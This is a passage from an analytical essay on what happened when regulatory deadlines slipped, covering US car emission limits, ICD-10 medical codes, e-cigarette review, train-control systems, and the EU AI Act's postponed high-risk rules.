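Frontier developers, however, get no permanent exemption for their models. A general-purpose model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the 2026 regulation did not change either date. If complying cost a developer 10 at the start and 2 a year, as in the hiring-tool example, releasing the model just before the cut-off would save it two years of annual costs, or 4. It would still have to pay the 10 in 2027, so a rush that cost 6 would not be worthwhile.

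The calculation changes if the developer withdraws the model within two years, because it then never pays for that model's compliance and saves up to 14. The next model doesn't get the same reprieve, so a developer that frequently releases new models has to meet the rules soon anyway. The four extra months for marking AI-generated content were worth even less.

The evidence that firms rush to beat a rule comes from trucks, timber and wetlands. Lagodinsky, Caroli and Vranken made predictions about AI but cited no release data, and the cut-off that worries them is still a year away. Researchers could test for a rush by comparing first releases of hiring and credit tools in the months around December 2027 with releases of similar software that the high-risk rules don't cover. They would have to collect much of the data themselves, because firms don't have to register exempt systems in the EU's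 public database of high-risk AI.

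## What did carmakers do when emission deadlines were moved?

Haulage companies bought trucks early because they knew when the next emission standard would start. American carmakers in the 1970s had to prepare for a much harder standard, and its date moved four times.

On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a cut of at least 90 percent in the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that new cars could emit. The limits were due in model year 1975, for which production would start in 1974. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress knew that existing technology could not meet the limits and wanted to make the industry invent something better, an approach known as technology-forcing. The law left the choice of technology to the firms (Johnson 2016, *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*).

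Congress had reason to distrust what carmakers said about their own readiness. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the catalytic converter, describes an earlier episode in California. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before model year 1967. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them from independent suppliers, which allowed it to make exhaust controls compulsory. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own devices by model year 1966.

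The 1970 law let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and could show that effective technology was not available. The table shows how the deadlines then moved, in model years.

| Decision | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits due | Nitrogen oxide limit due |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, December 1970 | 1975 | 0.4 grams per mile in 1976 |
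| EPA, April and July 1973 | 1976 | 0.4 in 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 0.4 in 1978 |
| EPA, early 1975 | 1978 | 0.4 in 1978 |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1.0 in 1981 |

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams took effect only with the next round of standards, in 1994.

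### The first suspension

Five companies applied for the extra year in spring 1972. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars, of which only one had met the limits. None had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to stay within the limits. The EPA had little other evidence. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how a court settlement had barred carmakers since 1969 from sharing their emission research, so nobody knew how far the technology had advanced.

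William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, adjusted the test results for the fuel, wear and maintenance he expected in 1975, decided that the carmakers had not proved their case, and refused the extension on 12 May. Henry Ford II had said the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Environment*. His company nevertheless prepared for it, and before the end of the year had a contract with Engelhard, a chemicals and metals company, for up to 60 percent of the catalytic converters it would need from 1975 to 1977. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust that turns pollutants into harmless gases.

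Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, told the EPA to reconsider (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). In theory the EPA could shut down any carmaker that missed the deadline, but the judges were sure it never would, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. The situation they described resembles the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott's paper set out four years later.

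An EPA official had argued that refusing the extension was safer, because the agency could still relax the limits if nobody met them but could hardly withdraw an extension that firms had relied on. The judges answered that relaxing the limits late would punish whichever company had prepared best. They thought Ford was ahead of General Motors, which had concentrated on a less effective catalyst. If GM failed in 1974, the government would probably lower the standard to what GM could meet, after Ford had already tooled up for a stricter one. Ford's cleaner cars would then be harder to sell, because the emission controls of the time made cars accelerate and start less well.

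The judges therefore objected to late relief, granted after carmakers had begun the roughly two years of tooling that a new model needed. They were much less worried about early relief. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a one-year suspension would add little to total pollution, since the 1974 standards had already cut emissions substantially.

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973, but replaced the suspended limits with interim ones. The figures come from his decision, which the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted in *Decision of the Administrator* (1973).

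| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| 1974 national standard | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim 1975 standard, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim 1975 standard, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Suspended 1975 standard | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The government delayed the deadline, but its interim limits still halved what new cars could emit. Ruckelshaus expected carmakers to need converters on every car sold in California, which was about a tenth of the national market, and on some cars sold elsewhere.

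By then he thought the converters would probably work. In GM's latest tests, three of six cars still met the original limits after 50,000 miles. But he worried about manufacturing, because nobody had mass-produced these converters and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. If the production lines failed, workers would be laid off. He wrote that he might have discounted such warnings from the carmakers alone, since they wanted the delay. But two suppliers gave similar warnings, even though they would lose sales if the deadline moved. A regulator judging whether an industry is ready can learn most from people who testify against their own interest.

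White (1973), in *The auto pollution muddle*, observed that all parties promptly condemned the compromise. Unlike an ordinary extension, it gave the companies another year but required them to spend it building converters. GM and Ford had themselves proposed starting with California, and Ruckelshaus wrote that he was holding them to that proposal.

### Why GM defended the deadline and Chrysler fought it

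Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 standards for several years. GM, which the judges had thought was behind, opposed the freeze. Its officials testified that converters were ready for the 1975 cars and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price.

GM had commercial reasons for saying so. One observer estimated that it had invested $215 million in converters, and its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's. A converter cleaned the exhaust after combustion, so engineers could tune the engine to burn less fuel. Like DuPont and Whirlpool in the examples Puller collected, GM had paid for a technology that was worth more under a strict rule. Ford had invested too but still wanted the freeze, so early investment does not reliably lead a firm to defend the deadline.

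Congress kept the interim standards. In model year 1975, GM put catalytic converters on all its cars, including small ones that could have met the standards without them. Chrysler put them on 75 percent of its cars, Ford on 70 percent and American Motors on about a third.

Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, examined why the companies had prepared so differently. According to a summary by Köhler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, they concluded that GM and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, while Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe the EPA would enforce the law. Apart from the single one-year suspension, Congress had only let the agency keep a company's non-compliant cars off the market, a penalty so drastic that the appeals judges also doubted it would be used.

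This could be consistent with the same economists' view that carmakers found emission deadlines harder to fight than safety deadlines. The EPA couldn't waive the emission deadline, but it also couldn't credibly punish a large company for missing it. A fine that rose with each gram over the limit would have been a more credible threat.

The companies' beliefs are also hard to separate from other differences between them. Chrysler was the smallest of the three and had fewer cars to spread research costs over. It also had a competing technology, the "lean-burn" engine, which used electronic spark control to burn fuel so completely that a car could meet the interim standards without a converter. The engine could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits, so Chrysler stood to gain from a long freeze whatever it thought of the EPA. Officials at Engelhard said Chrysler had dropped their company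 as a supplier to punish it for saying publicly that converters worked. Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons.

The delay helped Chrysler less than the company had hoped. It got the extra year but had to buy converters for three quarters of its cars. It then planned to put lean-burn engines in 200,000 cars of model year 1976 but cut that number to 65,000. Some observers suspected this was partly because stricter rules were coming. Freezing the standards at the 1974 level would have helped Chrysler much more and left GM with equipment that few cars needed. Most cars could not meet the interim standards without a converter, so those standards protected the companies that had invested early.

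The airbag rule of the same period had no such protection. Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the two rules in *Experiments in technology forcing* and argue that how a regulator implements a rule strongly affects which technologies firms develop. The companion study by Lee and colleagues gives the details. In 1970 the road-safety agency ordered carmakers to fit passive protection, in effect airbags, to front seats by July 1973. GM tested airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets and ordered 100,000 sensors. Ford waited, and in 1971 the agency accepted a cheaper alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. GM sold only 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then gave up and joined the opposition to the rule. Airbags became common only around 1990.

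GM lost by moving first on airbags but did reasonably well by investing in converters. One explanation is the agency's flexibility, and another is that customers did not want to pay for airbags in 1974. Lee and colleagues add that the two technologies differed in complexity and in how much carmakers depended on suppliers, so the contrast reflects more than credibility.

### Did the later delays slow invention?

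In early 1975 the EPA postponed the limits again, this time because converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulfates, a fear that proved unfounded. That June, President Ford asked Congress to hold the current standards until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb, Administrator of the Federal Energy Administration* (1975). Carmakers now had good reason to expect more delays.

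Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, used patents to track invention in the industry. They searched American patent records by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results, and found 2,098 emission-control patents that firms had applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by official estimates of what the control devices added to the cost of a car. They tested whether higher costs were associated with more patents in each of seven periods, allowing for the overall level of car patenting and, in some versions, for lasting differences among the 15 firms with the most patents.

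Patent applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when they began to rise again. For both carmakers and their suppliers, device costs and patents moved together in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two toughest laws. The link per dollar of device cost was about 20 times as strong in 1970–73. That comparison makes the 1970 law look more effective than it should, because devices were cheap then and cost about $746 a car by the mid-1980s, so an extra dollar was a much larger increase proportionally in 1970.

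Lee and colleagues think the 1977 postponement may explain why the link turned slightly negative in 1978–81, but the evidence is thin. The negative result disappears once they allow for differences among firms. Patenting had also started to fall in 1975, two years before Congress acted, although the deadline had already been moved three times by then. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry had largely invented what it needed by the mid-1970s and was only perfecting it. In addition, a fuel-economy law passed in 1975 gave engineers something else to work on.

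A more basic problem for studying deadlines is that the method compares each year's patents with the cost of devices in the previous year or the previous three years. A firm preparing for a future limit does its research before the device goes on sale, so past costs are a poor measure of what it expects. The study is therefore better evidence that strict laws produce inventions than that postponing those laws stops inventions.

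Dexter's history of the three-way converter shows more directly what happened during the delays. The converters of 1975 treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter removes all three if a sensor keeps the air-fuel mix within a narrow range. The supplier Universal Oil Products had proposed one in 1973, but in early 1975 a GM vice president still called it "a theoretical possibility".

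Volvo and Saab developed it with Engelhard and the German parts maker Bosch. Rising wages and a strong currency were making Swedish cars expensive in America, so the two companies hoped to compete on technology. In June 1976, while Congress was debating whether to put off the final limits until 1985, California published test results showing that Volvos with the system met all the original 1970 limits. The cars emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, against a limit of 0.4, and used less fuel than Volvos without the system.

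American carmakers replied that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, the system needed expensive fuel injection, and nobody had shown it would work on six-cylinder engines. Those limitations were real, but GM and Ford were selling versions in California within two years. By early 1978, GM had decided to fit three-way converters to all its American cars from model year 1981, when the nitrogen oxide limit was due to tighten.

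Research on catalytic converters continued through four postponements, but much of it was done outside Detroit and for the Californian market. California had set its own limits for 1977, including 1.5 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, compared with 2.0 nationally, so there was demand for better converters there regardless of what Congress did. A delay reduces investment less when a large customer or another government still wants the product.

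### California's electric cars and Europe's three-year average

In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003, which in practice meant battery cars. In 1996 it dropped the targets for years before 2003. It later let carmakers meet part of the 2003 target with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

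Critics call the mandate overreach because carmakers could not build compliant cars at a price buyers would pay. Lee and colleagues consider it a kind of success because it made companies develop a technology that threatened their existing business. Both can be right. Like the regulator in Yao's model, this one had trouble telling a hard problem from weak effort, and no evidence like Volvo's 1976 test emerged in time to settle the question.

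In the late 1990s, carmakers volunteered for a national low-emission programme that was stricter than federal law, because the EPA promised them stability and a single set of standards in place of separate federal and Californian ones. They evidently valued predictability enough to accept stricter rules.

The European Union made a smaller change in 2025. A tighter limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars applied that year, and the EU let carmakers meet it on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in 2025 alone. This is stricter than a postponement to 2027, which is how Petersson (2026) describes it in *Regulatory hold-up in the European car industry*, because a carmaker that exceeds the limit in one year has to make up the difference in another. For example, a carmaker with steady sales that is 6 percent over the limit in 2025 and exactly on it in 2026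 has to be 6 percent under it in 2027.

According to Petersson, manufacturers that had already invested heavily in electric cars, including Volvo Cars, objected that the decision made the rules less credible and gave them less reason to invest further. These firms may also have lost income. EU rules let carmakers pool their fleets, so a company with low emissions can charge a rival to join its pool, but a rival with three years to catch up has less need to pay.

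Petersson's bachelor's thesis models a Swedish and a German carmaker with different technical strengths. Without regulation, each invests in what it does best. A limit on fleet emissions makes both choose electric cars, but it costs one firm more, so that firm has reason to oppose the limit even while complying. The thesis explains the objections, but it has no sales or investment figures to show whether the decision slowed the move to electric cars.

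### How far the comparison with AI carries

Car emission standards are numerical limits, so the EPA could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile with a fixed test and demand the results from every manufacturer. In 1973 this allowed it to find out how close the industry was to complying and to choose an interim limit of 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile instead of 3.4. A duty to manage the risks of a hiring tool has no obvious halfway point. A government could still phase in such duties, for instance by requiring record-keeping first and full assessments later, but it would find it harder to check whether a developer was nearly ready or had barely started.

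The best argument for the 1973 suspension applies poorly to software. Ruckelshaus feared that new production lines would break down if every factory had to install catalytic converters at once, but AI developers have no production lines. Carmakers also didn't have the excuse of missing technical standards, as firms in the EU did, because they had known the emission limits and the test since 1971.

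Carmakers had to commit about two years ahead, so the appeals judges could tell roughly when relief would come too late to be fair. AI developers change their products within months and have less machinery that a delay could leave unused, so late relief should do less harm to those that prepared. Shorter product cycles also mean that a developer that doubts the deadline, as Chrysler did, could wait until a few months before the date to decide whether to believe it.

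Cleaner cars also drove worse in the early 1970s, so a carmaker that over-prepared had a less attractive product, whereas an AI developer that has tested its hiring tool thoroughly may find the tool easier to sell. And carmakers were not competing for a lead that one of them might hold permanently. When the EPA postponed a deadline, they sold dirtier cars for longer but had no reason to release new models faster. Their record is evidence about preparation and credibility, but it provides little evidence about whether delay would make frontier developers race harder.

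## Who gained and who lost when deadlines slipped in health records, e-cigarettes and rail?

The cost of the car postponements to companies that had prepared is hard to estimate. When the deadline for a new set of medical codes slipped twice, the US health department did estimate the cost to those that had prepared. Delay worked differently in two other US cases. E-cigarette makers got extra years of sales without a health review. Railways got three extra years regardless of what they had done, and up to two more if they could prove progress.

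### Medical codes

American doctors and hospitals put a code for each diagnosis on the bills they send to insurers. In 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told the industry to replace its ICD-9 codes with a more detailed set, ICD-10, on 1 October 2013. Everyone had to switch on the same day, because insurers would return bills with the wrong kind of code without paying them.

HHS announced in February 2012 that it might delay the switch, and in September it moved the date to October 2014. It estimated that the extra year would cost $1.0 billion to $6.6 billion but save $3.6 billion to $7.9 billion by avoiding returned bills and emergency borrowing. The costs and savings went largely to different organisations. HHS estimated that a hospital with more than 400 beds would lose between about $185,000 and $1.8 million, mainly by keeping project staff and contracts for another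 year. In its estimates, all the savings on borrowing went to practices with fewer than 50 doctors, at about $52,000 for each practice that would have missed the deadline. HHS counted no cost to small practices from the delay because it assumed that few had spent much yet.

HHS admitted that both estimates rested on thin evidence. For the cost, it assumed that a year's delay adds 10 to 30 percent to what an organisation has already spent or budgeted, a range it took from an informal poll of 50 health officials. For the savings, it used a survey in which about 26 percent of providers expected to miss the October 2013 date and 12 percent expected to still be unready three months later. A three-month delay might therefore have been enough for more than half of the late providers, but HHS considered only delays of one or two years.

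HHS rejected a two-year delay partly because it might signal a lack of commitment and make the industry fear another postponement. In February 2014 the head of the agency that runs Medicare promised no more delays. But on 1 April, six months before the postponed deadline, Congress used a law mainly about doctors' Medicare pay to bar HHS from requiring the codes before October 2015. HHS then chose the earliest date the law allowed as the new deadline.

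The table compares HHS's two estimates, in millions of dollars. The second set comes from HHS's *Administrative Simplification* (2014).

| Who pays | First delay | Second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Private health plans | 530–2,698 | 547–2,786 |
| Hospitals and large practices | 409–3,728 | 422–3,849 |
| State Medicaid programmes | 83–145 | 169–182 |
| Medicare | 5–10 | 21–32 |

The private figures barely changed because HHS carried them over from 2012. Medicare made a new estimate and expected to pay more than three times as much as before, because it had nearly finished preparing and now had to reprogram its systems to accept the old codes for another year. If private insurers and hospitals were equally close to ready, HHS's central estimate of $4.0 billion for the second delay is probably too low. This fits the view of the judges in the car case, who thought relief harmed prepared firms most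 when it came late.

### Whether preparation stopped

In *ICD-10* (Louie, 2012), testimony to a federal committee for a trade association of billing companies, Holly Louie said she had heard that some organisations stopped work as soon as the delay was first announced. They dismissed the people they had hired for the switch and spent the money on other things before HHS had set a new date. HHS had assured the industry a year earlier that the deadline would not change, and Louie warned that firms might take its future deadlines less seriously. Her association still supported a one-year delay, provided that HHS also set interim milestones and defined what "ready" meant.

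That definition mattered because the industry had just been through a smaller change, a new electronic format for claims. Insurers, software vendors and billing companies had all said they were ready for it in early 2010, before any of them could test their systems with one another's. When the format became compulsory in 2012, some insurers could not process it, and HHS twice put off enforcement before it moved the date for ICD-10.

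The evidence on the second delay is better because WEDI, an industry body, surveyed readiness repeatedly. In August 2014, two thirds of the providers in its survey had slowed or paused their work, according to Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress* (2014). About half had finished assessing how the change would affect them, the same share as ten months earlier. Software vendors and insurers kept going. The share of vendors with products on sale nearly doubled to two thirds, and the share of insurers testing with outside partners rose from under a quarter to over half.

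Vendors and doctors' practices may have responded so differently because a vendor can start selling as soon as it finishes, while a practice that finishes early gains nothing until the switch. Insurers and large hospitals also had teams that would have been expensive to break up and rebuild.

AJMC's *Providers Falling Behind on ICD-10 Readiness* reported that only 25 percent of providers said they had begun testing with outside partners by February 2015, down from 35 percent in August 2014. Respondents in every part of the industry listed uncertainty about further delays as a top obstacle, but competing priorities were an even bigger one, named by three fifths. The share of providers that had begun testing probably did not really fall, because a practice that has started testing still counts as having started. WEDI heard from 796 providers in February and 324 in August, so the later survey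 probably reached more practices that were behind.

Another survey was more encouraging. InformationWeek's *ICD-10 Delay* reported that most providers polled in May and June 2014 said they were using the extra year to prepare. Edifecs, which sells health software, sponsored the poll of 349 healthcare organisations, vendors and consultants. Both surveys could be accurate, because a practice that has slowed its preparations may still be doing some work.

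### An uneventful switch

Four months before the October deadline, fewer than half of physician practices told WEDI that they were ready or would be in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *WEDI ICD-10 survey results*. Very little went wrong when the deadline arrived. CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward* (2015) reported that Medicare received its usual 4.6 million claims a day and denied 10.1 percent of them in the first four weeks, compared with 10 percent normally. Medicare rejected only 0.09 percent for invalid ICD-10 codes. One large claims processor saw rejections spike during October, but by the end of the month insurers were rejecting fewer claims than usual, according to Health Data Management's *New ICD-10 Metrics Released*.

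Medicare had made the switch to ICD-10 easier by promising that for a year it would not deny doctors' claims merely because a code was not specific enough. Still, in a December 2015 survey of 360 practices, 34 percent reported that monthly revenue had fallen by up to 20 percent and 6 percent reported a larger fall, while 60 percent reported no change. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) collected such findings and concluded that the literature did not establish significant harm or benefit.

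The smooth switch could mean that the two extra years worked, since vendors used them to finish their products and insurers to test theirs. But fewer than half of practices surveyed in 2015 expected to be ready, and the switch still went smoothly. HHS had used the same sort of survey to justify the first delay, so it may have overestimated the damage that the 2013 date would have done. Many small practices probably needed only a software update and a few weeks of training, which they could put off until the date looked certain.

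### E-cigarettes and the rise of Juul

Delaying the medical codes mainly cost organisations inside the healthcare industry, but a delay in reviewing a nicotine product can harm people outside the industry that makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to regulate e-cigarettes in August 2016. Makers of products already on sale had until August 2018 to apply for authorisation, and could keep selling them for up to another year while the agency reviewed the applications. Any product launched after August 2016 legally needed authorisation first.

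In August 2017 the FDA postponed the application deadline for e-cigarettes to 2022 and let products stay on the market during the review, however long it took. The agency hoped e-cigarettes would draw adult smokers away from cigarettes, and thought makers needed time to prepare proper applications. Its argument was reasonable, because smoking kills far more Americans than e-cigarettes do and a rushed review could have removed products that helped people stop smoking.

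The main winner was Juul, a small device with high-nicotine pods that went on sale in 2015. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Juul sales rose from 2.2 million devices in 2016 to 16.2 million in 2017. By December 2017 Juul had nearly a third of the e-cigarette sales that retail data tracked, and by the end of 2018 it had about three quarters. The table shows use among teenagers, from the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey.

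| Year | High-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month | Rule at the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16.0% | No federal review |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Review about to become law |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Applications due in August 2018 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Applications due in 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Applications due in 2022 |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications due in May 2020 |

Health groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued the FDA over the delay. In May 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland found that the FDA had exceeded its authority and that the delay had played a role in the rise in youth use, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). The court also held that the agency had broken the law by changing the dates without first asking for public comment, as it noted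 in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019) on the remedy.

It is uncertain how much the delay contributed to the rise in youth use. The government finished the 2018 survey in the spring, before the original application date. Under the original schedule, Juul could still lawfully have been on sale throughout the period in which youth use nearly doubled. If it had applied on time, it could also have been on sale during the 2019 survey, because the review year would have run until August 2019. The delay therefore cannot have caused the rise simply by keeping Juul on sale. Juul's sales were also already growing very fast when the FDA announced the delay.

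The delay may also have contributed by changing companies' incentives. To win authorisation, a maker has to convince the FDA that its product protects public health overall, and the agency takes into account the teenagers who start using it. A company that expected to face this test within a year had a strong reason to keep its product away from schools. Moving the test to 2022 weakened that reason, while the gain from signing up customers stayed the same. The theory of regulatory threats predicts this anticipation effect, but the survey figures cannot separate it from the appeal of the product.

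Weak enforcement probably also mattered. Several rivals responded to Juul with their own high-nicotine pods. Any that first went on sale after August 2016 were illegal without authorisation, but the FDA did little at first to stop them. A company that held back a new product to obey the cut-off lost ground to competitors that ignored it and to those whose products were old enough to be exempt.

### The court's deadline

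The FDA told the court that any deadline should be at least ten months away, with a further year for review, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the groups that sued. *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (American Lung Association, 2019) reports that in July 2019 Judge Paul Grimm ordered e-cigarette makers to apply by 12 May 2020. In his view, makers had long known that they would have to apply, so any hardship was "of their own making", as quoted in the American Lung Association's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review of E-Cigarettes*. He also found "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the review, as quoted by the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network.

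The companies were probably responding to their incentives. Applications were expensive, the FDA had shown it would move the date, and applying early brought no advantage in the shops. Under the 2017 policy, a firm that applied in 2018 would have risked refusal four years before its competitors.

Youth e-cigarette use fell from 27.5 to 19.6 percent between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, before the court's deadline arrived. The prospect of review may have made companies more careful, but other events in those months could also have reduced use. An outbreak of lung injuries frightened users, Juul stopped selling most of its flavours, Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and the FDA acted against flavoured cartridges. The fall is therefore a poor measure of the deadline's effect, just as the earlier rise is a poor measure of the delay's effect.

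The pandemic pushed the deadline back one last time, to 9 September 2020. Companies applied for authorisation of more than six million products. The FDA missed its target of deciding within a year, especially for the largest brands. It refused Juul in 2022, suspended the refusal within weeks and authorised the device in 2025. By then Juul had lost its lead to a rival, Vuse, and unauthorised disposable devices had taken much of the market. Even if a government postpones a rule until firms are ready, its own staff may not be ready to apply it.

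### Automatic brakes for trains

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is going too fast or heading for the wrong track. After a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people in 2008, Congress ordered the main railways to install it by the end of 2015.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that three of the four largest freight railways would miss the deadline and finish in 2017 or later, and it suggested that Congress extend the deadline, according to SMART Union's *GAO issues PTC report, urges flexibility*. METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reports that in September 2015 two thirds of the railways GAO reviewed expected to miss the deadline, most by one to five years.

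A bill to extend the deadline had stalled after an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia that May, killing eight people. Several freight railways then warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals in January if the deadline stayed in place, because running without the system would be illegal. Congress extended it in October. As with the car companies in the 1970s, shutting down a whole industry was too drastic a threat for the government to carry out.

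But Congress made part of the delay conditional on progress. Railways had until the end of 2018, and those that had met certain milestones by then could get up to two more years. A railway had to have installed all its equipment, acquired its radio frequencies and trained its staff. It also had to be running the system on part of its network, or at least testing it there with trains in service, though smaller railways could ask the regulator to approve an equivalent. GAO noted that the regulator had to approve the extension for any railway that met the conditions. The regulator also published each railway's progress every quarter, so that Congress and local newspapers could see which ones were behind.

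### What the milestones did

Early in 2018 the railways still looked badly behind. GAO calculated that as many as two thirds of the 29 commuter railways might not have left enough time to finish or to qualify for an extension through live testing. At a U.S. Senate (2018) hearing, a senator said that 7 to 19 railways risked not qualifying for any extension. At the end of June, about half of the 40 railways were still installing equipment, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018). Amtrak and the largest freight railways were further along.

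Being late was a poor sign of how hard a railway had tried. Even the better-prepared railways needed more time. Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) reported that only eight railways, all of which ran commuter trains, expected to finish by the end of 2018. A commuter line may have one route and one type of train, while a large freight company has to equip thousands of locomotives and make them work with the systems of every railway whose tracks they use.

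By the end of the year, almost all the railways had qualified for the two-year extension. A year later, more than three quarters were in advanced testing or had the system working on their own tracks, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2020). On 29 December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track where it was required.

The milestones probably helped the slowest railways most. Under the 2015 deadline, a railway that was five years behind got the same relief as one that was a few months behind. In 2018, a railway that hadn't installed its equipment would get no extension and would face penalties, and many of the railways GAO had worried about finished installing theirs within months. However, GAO had no comparison group, and the railways reported their own progress. They had also been working on the system for a decade, and perhaps most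 would have finished by 2020 under any rule that Congress seemed willing to enforce.

The milestones also had the drawback that nearly every railway could meet them, which in practice moved the deadline from 2018 to 2020. Some railways were clearly aiming for the extension rather than the original date.

Railways compete with each other less than e-cigarette makers do, so those that prepared early did not lose customers to those that waited. They did lose some of the benefit of their investment, because automatic braking protects a line fully only when every train on it has the equipment. The delay harmed passengers and crews more seriously. In December 2017 an Amtrak train crashed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a bend at more than twice the speed limit, killing three people. Automatic braking was not yet in use on that line, and federal investigators concluded that it would have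 prevented the crash.

### Who paid, and why the last deadline held

| Rule | First deadline | Deadline that held | What an unprepared firm faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 codes | October 2013 | October 2015 | Insurers would return its bills |
| E-cigarette applications | August 2018 | September 2020 | The FDA could order its products off the market |
| Positive train control | December 2015 | December 2020 | The regulator could fine it, with no further extension available |

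Only the medical codes case has an official estimate of what delay cost the firms that had prepared. Those firms also bore most of the cost of that delay, because the rule mainly changed how the industry kept its own records. The other two rules protected people outside the industry, so delay left teenagers and train passengers without that protection for longer. Nobody submits a bill to regulators for that harm, so it is easy to leave out when a company asks for more time.

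Firms that had prepared for a deadline lost most when their rivals could use the delay to take customers from them. An e-cigarette maker could use a year without review to win customers who might stay. The health insurers and hospitals had wasted money on staff and contracts, but they did not lose patients to competitors as a result. AI developers that sell hiring or credit tools are more like the e-cigarette makers in this respect, though their buyers are companies, which can ask for evidence of testing.

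The final deadlines held for different reasons. For e-cigarettes, a court took the decision away from the agency that had granted the delay. For the railways, Congress had written into law both the last date and the only way to extend it. Congress could have postponed the medical codes a third time, but by 2015 the vendors and insurers had finished most of their work and had more to lose from another delay than from the switch. The earlier delays to the codes may have helped the final date hold, because they left more organisations with money at stake.

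Whether the consequence was credible also mattered more than how large it was. Returning every old-style bill in 2013 would have left small practices short of cash, and fining every railway in 2016 might have stopped the trains, so the government backed down in both cases. The threats became more credible as fewer organizations stood to be hurt, which was only a minority of practices by 2015 and hardly any railways by the end of 2020.

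The effect of delay is hard to isolate in these cases because no similar group of firms faced the original deadline, and the technology and politics changed in the meantime. These cases are also easy to find because they went wrong in public, with lawsuits, crashes or billions of dollars at stake. When a government moves a deadline by six months and firms finish their work without trouble, there is seldom an audit or court ruling to record it.

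## What did postponing the EU's high-risk AI rules change?

Audits, court rulings and accident reports document the American delays. The EU's postponed AI rules won't apply until December 2027, so there is much more evidence so far about how the authorities behaved than about how firms responded.

### From refusal to postponement

In July 2025 a group of large European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but on 19 November it proposed its own postponement. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reported that the Commission was under pressure from the United States and that it insisted the changes were minor.

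The proposal was part of a larger package that would also change data protection law. Legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the high-risk rules did, according to White & Case. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to ToolMint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

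For eight months, then, firms knew a postponement was likely but couldn't count on it. In the earlier preparation example, preparing costs a firm 10 and being unprepared when the rule applies costs it 25. Suppose the firm had to decide in spring 2026 whether to finish its preparations for August, and was sure the rule would apply eventually. If it waited and the date moved by 16 months, paying the 10 later would be equivalent to paying 8.8 now. Waiting would be cheaper only if the chance of a postponement was above 93 percent. If the firm thought disorganised authorities would halve its loss from being unprepared, that threshold would fall to 68 percent.

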